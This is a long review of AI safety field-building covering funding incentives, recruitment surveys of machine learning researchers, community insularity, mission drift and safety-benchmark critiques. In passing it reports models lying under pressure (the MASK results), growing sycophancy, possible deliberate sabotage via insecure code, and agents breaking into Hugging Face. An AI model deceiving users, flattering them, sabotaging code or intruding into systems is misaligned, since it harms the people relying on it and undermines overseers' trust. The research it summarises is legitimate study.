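Experiments in public services give better evidence on who applies, because employers can advertise the same job on different terms. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment in Mexico that randomly set the advertised wage for community development workers at either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted applicants who were more able and at least as interested in public service.

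*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found a less reassuring result in Uganda. Higher advertised earnings for a new health job attracted more applicants but put off the most socially motivated people, who tended to stay longer and perform better. People took the high pay as a sign that the job did less for the community.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) compared two advertisements for a health job in Zambia, one stressing career prospects and the other service to the community. The career advertisement attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average. But the most able of them were just as public-spirited as those who answered the other advertisement, and recruiters hired mainly from this group. Those hired through the career advertisement did better work, and child malnutrition in their areas was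 25 per cent lower.

These jobs are far from AI research, but the Zambian result shows why selection matters. Suppose a fellowship with modest pay gets 200 applicants, of whom 150 are committed to the work. Higher pay brings 600 applicants, of whom 250 are committed. The selectors' tests pass 80 per cent of the committed applicants and 20 per cent of the others. With higher pay, the committed share of those who pass falls from 92 to 74 per cent, but their number rises from 120 to 200, so the fellowship can choose abler people. To keep the share at 92 per cent, the tests would have to pass only about 5 per cent of the uncommitted applicants.

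Application forms are unlikely to be that accurate, since MATS's data predicted mentors' later ratings poorly. Watching someone work for several months is a better test. Commitment also matters more in jobs where bad work is hard to detect. A careerist who builds useful software does little harm, because users will notice if it fails, but one who judges whether safety methods work can advance for years on overconfident results before anyone finds out.

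### Who can afford low or insecure pay

Frugality used to be good evidence of sincerity, because few people would live on very little just to impress others. But low pay keeps out people with children, debts or no savings. Several people in the 2022 discussion argued that decent salaries would bring in talented people from poorer families, who often grow up believing that financial security comes first. Someone with living costs of $3,000 a month would need $18,000 in savings to spend six months trying to enter the field.

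*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* is one person's account of spending six months treating their paid work as a side project while trying to enter the field. After a conference in London, they decided to focus on being visible and signalling their alignment. They redesigned their portfolio and took a short course, but still had no contract. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that scarce, insecure work can also push people to display commitment, as plentiful money was thought to do in 2022.

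Bene, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI safety "gig economy" of fellowships, short grants and job searches, and notes that nobody has published figures on how many people seriously pursuing the field have stable jobs. In another forum discussion, *AI safety is maturing is its generalist talent pipeline*, one participant compares a career that depends on donors' discretion to rolling dice. According to the post, the field has become steadily more institutionalised. That might make it more attractive to careerists, but it could also give people without savings or connections their first realistic way in.

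### Honesty between funders, grantees and applicants

A funder needs to hear when a project is failing, but the person who knows best is usually the grantee, whose income depends on it. In *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a staff member at Senterra Funders, which supports work on animal welfare, says that people are fairly often less than fully honest when they approach major donors. Some present a project as serving the donor's cause when they have another aim, or ask for advice when they want money. James Özden, who works at a foundation, noticed that people listened to him more attentively and laughed more at his jokes. These accounts mostly come from outside AI safety, but AI safety grantees have similar reasons to flatter donors.

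The Senterra staff member suggests that Anthropic's employees give through funds they trust, so that hundreds of charities don't pitch to them directly. One reader replied that this would leave decisions to a few dozen people with similar views. Giving through funds would reduce pressure on the donors, but charities would have more reason to flatter the fund managers.

In *What just happened?*, a former OpenAI researcher argues that an extreme fear of criticising powerful people stopped the alignment community from challenging AI companies. They recently found that they had once downvoted a post critical of the community's approach, and think they did so for fear of alienating OpenAI. This is one person's interpretation of events that others remember differently, though an admission of one's own fault deserves some weight. Money was only part of the pressure, because jobs, friendships and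 access to the companies also depended on the same people.

In December 2025 a forum post, *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, reopened the 2022 dispute because Anthropic's employees would soon have money to give. One commenter recalled being reluctant to insult Bankman-Fried even after the crash, in case he became influential again. Another feared that grantmakers, to avoid offending new donors, would stop recommending campaigns to pause AI development.

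Some applicants distrust employers too. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* accused organisations of encouraging doubtful candidates to apply so the organisations could boast of tiny acceptance rates. There is no evidence of that motive, and employers may instead want to avoid missing good people who underrate themselves.

### How the money looks to outsiders

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of having cared about AI all along while using global poverty to attract donors and recruits. Some early leaders did discuss how to present AI risk to newcomers, but the accusation doesn't account for the large sums that members gave, and still give, to fight malaria and poverty. People may still believe it, because a newcomer who arrives to help the poor and finds that most of the paid jobs are in AI could reasonably feel misled.

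In *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* (2026), another forum user worried that publicity about tens of billions in new giving would attract the wrong people. A commenter objected to calling people vultures for sensibly looking for funding, and said good projects could come from leaders who had thought little about effective altruism. The commenter also recalled little mainstream criticism of how easily grants were given before FTX collapsed, because most people never thought about it. Suspicion may therefore matter most among potential recruits and other funders, who look more closely than the public.

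### Safeguards

The motivation research supports paying secure salaries that someone can raise a family on, without bonuses for publishing. When advertising, recruiters can also follow Rosenfeld's suggestion to explain why a project matters before saying that cost shouldn't stop anyone from doing it. The Ugandan experiment gives this some support, since people there treated high pay as information about the job.

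Longer grants would give grantees more freedom to criticise their funders. One reader of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested giving them to groups whose independence matters most, with some independent protection against losing the money. Another reader wanted applicants to show that they had already done something new on the problem. Such work is hard to fake, but requiring it favours people who can afford to work unpaid. Funders could solve this by paying for a short first project and offering a long grant only if it goes well.

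Publishing the reasons for funding decisions would help outsiders check for favouritism, but applicants would also learn what to write to get funded. Reports on what each project achieved would be harder to exploit, and would show whether confident applicants had done what they promised.

Conflicts of interest are common in the field because grantmakers and grantees often know each other socially. Some people in the 2022 discussion defended grants to friends, arguing that years of acquaintance reveal more than an interview. Others thought friendship makes people overrate each other. A grantmaker can still use what they know about a friend by writing it down, declaring the friendship and leaving the decision to a colleague.

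Organisations that accept money from people with large stakes in AI companies could disclose how much they receive and cap its share of their budgets. Disclosure alone would warn readers but leave the organisations just as dependent on the money.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures in AI safety. An independent group could start with an anonymous yearly survey asking grantees whether they had held back criticism of a funder. If the share who said yes rose as funding grew, that would be a good reason to lengthen grants and tighten the caps.

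## What attracts and what repels researchers from outside the field

Alignment research is short of people who can supervise others and judge their results, and many such people work elsewhere in AI. Whether they join depends partly on how someone explains the problem to them and partly on what they think of the people already working on it. There is more evidence about the effect of the explanation than about the effect of the community, but much of it dates from 2022 and comes from people who wanted to recruit researchers.

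### Three early studies of the message

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

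Gates put two arguments to researchers: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were split on both. Many of those who disagreed expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or to catch any faults in testing before release.

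Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for one conversation, but people were reporting to the project that had interviewed them. There was also no comparison group to show whether some would have changed their minds anyway as models improved.

Fewer people wanted to work on the problem. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested in alignment research, and almost all of these wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific question or some incentive. The true share was probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. People who weren't interested mostly had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

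Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave 28 randomly chosen conference authors the same eight introductory readings and talks. The researchers scored each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI" scored highest on all three questions. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which effective altruists tend to admire, was the least liked. The researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for experimental evidence.

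The sample is too small for a precise ranking. Steinhardt's piece scored 5.7 for liking and the runner-up, a talk by Gates, scored 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, so the gap could easily be chance. Participants could see Gates's name, so politeness may have raised the talk's score. Everyone also read the pieces in the same order, which may have affected their reactions to the later ones.

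The third study, *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), is less formal. It describes 100 to 200 conversations, some very short, mostly with doctoral students. Hobbhahn was also a doctoral student at the time and now runs the nonprofit Apollo Research. Most people were more open than Hobbhahn had expected. They responded best to technical problems, such as the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a model, and took Hobbhahn less seriously when the pitch began with human extinction. Many could easily imagine a government using AI for surveillance, but not a model causing harm that nobody intended. Senior academics were the quickest to dismiss the subject, though Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors.

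Even people who agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could help rarely changed what they did. They needed publications to get their next job, and they knew that colleagues might not take AI safety seriously. Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convert people and found that it worked better to explain the problem and then suggest a topic close to the listener's own. For instance, someone who trained agents using rewards might study how to design the rewards.

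### What newer surveys found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of the 1,090 emailed. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

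Many of the researchers Field surveyed knew little about the ideas behind alignment research. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A third knew as little about the alignment problem. Those who knew more were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

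The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Knowing the term was almost unrelated to whether people thought researchers should be concerned. The sample also included some safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks. Anyone who is already worried also has more reason to read about the risks.

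Field's own experiment gives another reason for doubt. Participants gave their views before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. The passages were a summary of alignment worries by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; a vivid scenario of the near future; a warning about several technologies; and an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read may also be less persuasive than a conversation in which people can raise objections.

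O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a much larger survey from University College London. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 complete responses. They asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most, and 3,718 wrote an answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and 4.0 per cent named aligning or controlling AI.

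The UCL team sees the low share of answers naming existential risk as a corrective to the attention the subject receives. But the answers were so varied that every worry had a low share. Bias got 4.5 per cent and privacy 4.0 per cent, and few people would call either a fringe concern. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the answers by hand for the team. The share naming existential risk was similar in universities and companies, and Karanam thinks the idea has spread beyond a Silicon Valley niche.

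The research group AI Impacts had instead asked conference authors how likely it was that AI better than people at every task would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as an example. In 2022, 48 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the 2023 figure as 38 per cent. The fall doesn't show that researchers became less worried, because AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two conferences to six publication venues. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. But their own question doesn't record a researcher's fear of extinction if that researcher worries slightly more about misinformation.

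For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from around the world each chose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Of these experts, 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could let AI cause serious harm. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent.

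| Survey | Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | At least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome | 48% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 38% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 answers | 3,718 | Existential risk is their main worry | 3.4% |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 | Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
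| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published 2026 | 272 | Dangerous capabilities are among their top three concerns | 21.6% |

The shares range from 3.4 to 77 per cent mainly because the questions differ. Most researchers seem to approve of someone working on catastrophic risks, and a few think almost exclusively about those risks.

Even the lowest figure leaves plenty of people to recruit. If 3.4 per cent of the 165,226 authors on the UCL team's sampling list are most worried about existential risk, that is about 5,600 people, several times the size of the whole AI safety field. Only about 4 per cent of those invited gave usable answers, so the respondents may not be typical, but even half the estimated share would be about 2,800 people.

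### What has changed since 2022

The subject has become more respectable. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the community worried about existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer in December 2025 that safety had become an extremely popular topic. That month, more than 300 researchers attended an alignment workshop just before NeurIPS, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). One 2025 paper in ICML's section for papers that argue for a position has "existential risk" in its title, as listed in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026).

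Better models have also made the problem easier to picture. Gates found that people who accepted the arguments about risk usually also expected advanced AI to arrive. In the UCL survey, 5 per cent of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. Of the people Field asked, 42 per cent thought such AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Those answers predate the recent growth in models' time horizons, so fewer people might think so now.

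Some of the stigma remains. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Staff at frontier companies said they discussed it regularly and that their leaders encouraged them to. One participant said that raising such ideas in universities could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said academics feared losing funding. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

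These interviews show why someone might keep quiet, but not how many people do. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join companies, so the workplace may not explain the difference. All of these surveys came out before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some of Gates's interviewees had wanted evidence like this of misbehaviour in a real system, but nobody seems to have measured whether the break-in changed researchers' minds.

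### Whether talk of existential risk keeps people away

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to safety for other reasons. They add that it may lead the public to think the field deals only with extinction, and that people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures they would otherwise support.

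To show how much safety research has other aims, one literature review searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed papers. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term linked to the design, training, use or removal of a system. The search found 2,666 papers, not counting duplicates, and the reviewers added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. They screened the titles and abstracts, then read the full texts of the papers that remained. They kept those whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI and whose lessons went beyond one application.

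Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the remaining 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as training data with wrong labels. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including systems that exploit their own reward signal, and contained the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. They don't deny that existential risk matters, and they want research on it to continue.

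The review shows that many people do safety research without mentioning extinction. It can't show how common each topic is in the field, because its search terms, such as "robust", affected which topics it found. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most work that hadn't been peer reviewed, where researchers worried about existential risk often publish. The review can't show whether talk of existential risk drove anyone away, because it covers people's papers and not their reasons for joining or avoiding a field.

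Other evidence suggests that emphasizing existential risk does put some people off. Gates and Burns's readers disliked the emphasis, and Hobbhahn's listeners took the technical pitch more seriously. In the UCL survey, 5.1 per cent named hype as their main worry, and fewer named existential risk. Researchers who care about present harms such as discrimination also have little contact with safety researchers. An analysis of more than 6,000 papers from the two fields found that most links stayed within one field and only a fragile set of connections joined them. But different interests could produce that pattern even if neither side repelled the other.

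*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a philosophical case for a broad definition that covers social harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, as well as catastrophes. This might make more people feel welcome, but it wouldn't by itself add anyone to alignment research, because someone who studies discrimination in hiring software would keep doing the same work and it would now be called AI safety.

A reader of Gates and Burns's study raised a more serious objection. The two readings most direct about existential risk may have been Carlsmith's and one by Ajeya Cotra, both of which were unpopular, while some of the popular readings emphasized it less. Researchers may have liked the gentler readings because they left out the field's central concern, and people who join after reading them might choose topics that have little to do with it. The study can't settle this because the readings differed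 in several ways. For example, Carlsmith's talk was both more philosophical and more direct about extinction than Steinhardt's piece.

Another reader thought it risky to assume that the arguments were right and only needed better presentation. Some machine learning researchers knew the basic arguments and still rejected them, possibly for good reasons. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post, warns that recruiters who can't anticipate common objections are unlikely to persuade the machine learning community. It also suggests that people might be able to do useful work without their own view on why AI safety matters. If so, a recruiter can leave extinction out of the opening pitch as long as the research problem is well chosen.

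### Liking an argument, agreeing with it and acting on it

Recruiters can easily mistake a friendly reception for success. A researcher who enjoys a well-written essay may still reject its conclusion, or accept it and carry on with their own work.

| What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Liking | Readers scored the most popular introduction 5.7 out of 7 |
| Belief | 51 per cent of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect |
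| Some action at work | 15 per cent of Gates's interviewees reported one |
| Research topic | Nobody has measured it, and Hobbhahn thought it rare |

If Gates's figures are accurate, about three in ten of those whose beliefs changed also did something new at work. That could have been as little as raising the subject with a colleague, so probably fewer changed their research.

Academics who don't switch to alignment research can still help it, because they review papers, advise students and sit on committees that award grants. A professor who considers alignment a legitimate subject may let a doctoral student work on it, even if the professor never does. Hobbhahn came to think this mattered more than it had first seemed.

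The gap between agreeing that the problem matters and working on it also suggests that better persuasion has limited value. Researchers who already agree still need a project they can do, a venue that will publish it and some confidence that it won't end their careers, and a more frightening introduction doesn't provide any of these.

### How the community formed its culture

Researchers who become interested soon meet a community with its own habits. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Their work, which Ahmed presented at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, traces how the community grew through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

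Student clubs, online forums and employers can reinforce one another's influence. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a university club, reads about the dangers of superintelligence and follows the debates on forums. The student chooses a career that seems likely to reduce the risk, joins a technology company and keeps reading papers that members post on the same forums. By then, most of the people who advise the student, judge their ideas and might hire them have similar views about what matters. Someone who enters the field in mid-career has none of this background.

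This explains how a small group could train people quickly without much help from universities. But the study deliberately covers only one community, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, theoretical physics. The student is also invented, and real members disagree more than the story might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, reports more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer expected.

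Law professor Kevin Frazier also doubts that the community is insular. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), he points out that the community has members in many countries and disciplines, including people who build AI for a living. But he counts almost anyone who shares the community's concerns, even if they have never called themselves a member, so the field could still hire mostly from a few circles.

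### Criticism of the field's distance from academia

Transformer made the most detailed case that the field is too insular, in the December 2025 article that quoted Krueger and Saphra. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, funders, friends and partners are often the same people. Transformer argued that people in such a small world can mistake agreement for truth.

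Saphra compared academics' distrust of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. The field's online publishing habits can add to this distrust. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, which has also hosted posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls techno-eugenics. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, researchers must do more than work in alignment. They have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by first posting good work on LessWrong. A professor with many conference papers might see little reason to do that.

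Researchers who work apart from academia can also waste effort. University researchers who study language models have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the mechanisms inside a model, ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Hobbhahn noticed something similar in 2022, when academics pointed out papers on interpretability and robustness that people in AI safety didn't know. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

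The field's leaders are also more pessimistic than most outsiders. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median chance of 25 per cent that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control before 2100. In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, fewer than half of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. The questions aren't identical, and the leaders may be right, since they have spent longer on the subject. But a newcomer who thinks the risk is 3 per cent and still worth reducing could feel out of place.

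Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on existential risk raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. This criticism concerns the movement's politics and explains little about why researchers stay away.

### What experienced professionals found when they tried to enter

In 2026, 18 professionals who had moved into AI safety mid-career or were trying to do so gave interviews about the change, as did seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals came from technology, policy, law, consulting, health care and other fields. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. Several had left secure jobs.

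Applicants faced other problems besides low acceptance rates. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Nine candidates didn't know which qualifications or signals employers wanted. Three organisations admitted having trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about a candidate's values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as attendance at its events and use of its vocabulary.

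Employers also make assumptions about other professions. One person with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The person replied that public health workers constantly have to act under great uncertainty.

Seven of the professionals came to see continuing as unsustainable, and five had started their own projects. One remedy they suggested was a guide matching jobs in other industries to jobs in AI safety, so that a product manager, for instance, could see where their skills might fit.

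These accounts don't show how outsiders fare in general. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in hiring, which probably attracted frustrated people. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Most of the professionals also wanted jobs in operations, policy or management, so their experience may not match that of a machine learning professor. Employers also complained, for instance about people with impressive CVs who then did badly in work trials. What employers said about their own questions is the most convincing evidence, since they had little reason to invent it.

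### What a close community gains

Research moves faster in a close-knit field. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. On a forum, a researcher can post a result and get detailed criticism within days, and anyone can read it for free. People who trust each other can also share unfinished ideas and failed experiments that they would leave out of a paper. Peer review has its own problems, as overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots.

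Hiring within a network saves time too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet. This makes sense for each employer but can hurt the field. Suppose 30 people whom employers know and 300 strangers apply for similar jobs, and that 20 per cent of the known applicants and 5 per cent of the strangers would be excellent. Of the 21 excellent applicants, 15 would be strangers, so if every employer considered only people they knew, the field would miss 71 per cent of the excellent applicants.

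The numbers are invented, but they show why insiders can find the system efficient while capable outsiders find it closed. They also give a reason to keep the network but add a cheap way to test strangers, such as a short paid task. Researchers could keep posting on forums and also send their best results to conferences, where people who don't know the forums will see them. Writing conference papers takes time, but the field needs reviewers and supervisors from universities, who are more likely to trust work in a familiar form.

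### Which approaches the evidence favours

The best-supported way to attract researchers is to offer them a concrete technical problem close to their current work. Gates's interviewees asked for this, and Hobbhahn found it the most useful thing to offer. The evidence is moderate, since both studies date from 2022 and neither followed people long enough to see whether their research changed. The approach also fits what is known about academic careers, because a specialist in reward design, for example, can start on a related alignment problem using their existing skills and can probably publish the result.

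The evidence for using papers by respected peers is weaker. Gates and Burns's readers preferred them, and Hobbhahn noticed that academics took a paper more seriously than a blog post. Field's participants also responded most favourably to Russell's passage, though it didn't clearly change their views. The choice of author may therefore determine whether a busy researcher reads something, but have much less effect on what they do afterwards.

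Opening with a technical problem seems to work better than opening with extinction, at least in universities. But the evidence doesn't justify hiding the reason for the work. Someone who later learns that a recruiter left out the main motive could feel misled, and the researchers already most worried about existential risk may be the easiest to recruit. A recruiter can describe the problem first, briefly explain its connection to existential risk, and answer questions frankly. Recruiters have less need for caution at a frontier company, where staff discuss these risks openly.

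The evidence for changes to the community, such as clearer hiring criteria and more publishing at conferences, comes mostly from interviews and individual complaints. Clearer criteria are still worth trying because they are easy to introduce. An employer looking for good judgement can say what would count as evidence of it, and leave out questions about which events a candidate has attended.

Recruiters could settle the argument over the message with an experiment. They could write to machine learning researchers and randomly vary whether the letter mentions existential risk and whether it suggests a problem in the researcher's own specialty. A year later they could check who had applied for a grant, started a project or published something relevant. If one version led 10 per cent of people to act and the other 5 per cent, about 870 researchers would be enough to detect the difference reliably.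 Independent experts should judge the resulting projects without knowing which letter each person received, because a letter that attracts twice as many people is no better if most of them work on something other than alignment.

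## How recruiting widely can blur the field's aim

A field can recruit thousands of able people and still neglect the problem it was founded to work on. Mission drift is a field's gradual move away from its original problem. It can happen without bad faith, since each newcomer may have a sensible reason for choosing a slightly different topic.

### How newcomers shift a field

Some newcomers relabel their existing work as safety research, and money for safety gives them a reason to do so. One reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* imagines a start-up that trains models to navigate Wikipedia and calls this safety work because the models then make fewer false statements. The reader thinks the training mainly makes the models more capable.

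Others choose problems that are easy to publish on. A MATS mentor who walked around a recent poster session there thought most projects were shallow. The mentor blamed this partly on the programme's short length and partly on incentives, because fellows' careers benefit most from visible results.

Newcomers can also outnumber the people who held the original concern. If the field grows by 25 per cent a year, as Kidd estimates, and 10 per cent of researchers leave each year, those who were there five years ago make up only 19 per cent of it. The newcomers then review most of the papers and make most of the hiring decisions, even if nobody has lowered any standard.

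Finally, newcomers' results can speed up capabilities research, as earlier work on training models with human ratings did. A keyword search for that method and related ones found 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025.

Work that improves products can still help safety. Another of Kidd's readers points out that current models often write insecure code by mistake, so a developer who finds a security hole can't tell whether the model left it deliberately. If models rarely made such mistakes, sabotage would be easier to spot.

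Some people recruited to work on AI safety go into capabilities research instead. One reader helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The reader's most obvious success was a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left saying they would work on it. A few months later, that person took a job in capabilities research at OpenAI. Such cases seem uncommon. Kidd estimates that about 2 per cent of MATS alumni do capabilities research at frontier companies.

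### What a history of research directions shows

A history compiled in 2026 gives the broadest evidence of how the field's topics have changed. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as papers, grants, public statements and the founding of organisations. The compiler assigned each event to one of 18 research directions and grouped the directions into families. One family, foundations and strategy, covers forecasting, humanity's long-term future, mathematical theories of ideal agents, and how machines could learn human values. Its share of events fell from 67 per cent in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety's share rose to about 60 per cent.

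Foundations and strategy had about five recorded events in the last two and a half years, nearly as many as the six in the first nine years. Its share fell from 67 per cent to 6 per cent because the other categories grew. The first period has only nine events in total, while the last has 82, leaving out grants.

The compiler searched recent years in much more detail than early ones, and counted a new institute the same as a single paper. Every event recorded up to 2012 was the founding of an organisation. The shares are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers worked on each topic.

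The shift may also be progress. In 2005 nobody had a capable AI system to experiment on, so researchers could only reason about imaginary ones. They can now hide a goal in a real model and test whether other researchers can find it. Newcomers are also not the only cause of the decline. In 2024 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed, and MIRI, the main institution doing the mathematical work, turned from research to communications and policy.

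The history is consistent with mission drift, but it would look much the same if researchers had found better methods. Telling the two apart requires judging whether the newer work helps with the original problem.

### Safety benchmarks that measured capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, measure safety or just general ability. In the paper, "safetywashing" means presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

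They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as an overall capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

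| Benchmark | Safety property it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of stronger models, using questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Supervision of stronger models, using hard science questions | 0.78 |
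| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 0.68. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could raise its score on them just by training a larger model. The negative figures mean that more capable models scored worse. For example, they flattered users more and contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

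Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons capability work passes for safety work. People assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe projects in terms that grantmakers like. The study didn't measure how common any of these is.

Research that uses a benchmark can still be useful when scores correlate highly with general ability. Stronger models do better on QuALITY, for instance, but that can't explain why the same judge does better after hearing a debate. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but warn that researchers tend to stop following such rules. Early studies of how models cope with corrupted data adjusted scores for general ability, but later studies did not.

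These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Some of the same team have since built a test that separates honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions neutrally, then put them under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. A model counted as lying if it contradicted its own neutral answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

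Other researchers kept producing benchmarks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 and finds that new ones appeared at a rapidly rising rate until 2023, then more slowly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 and finds that 81 per cent test only known risks their designers defined in advance. This is partly what one would expect when people choose problems that are easy to publish on, since a fixed list of prompts is much easier to score than a search for unknown failures.

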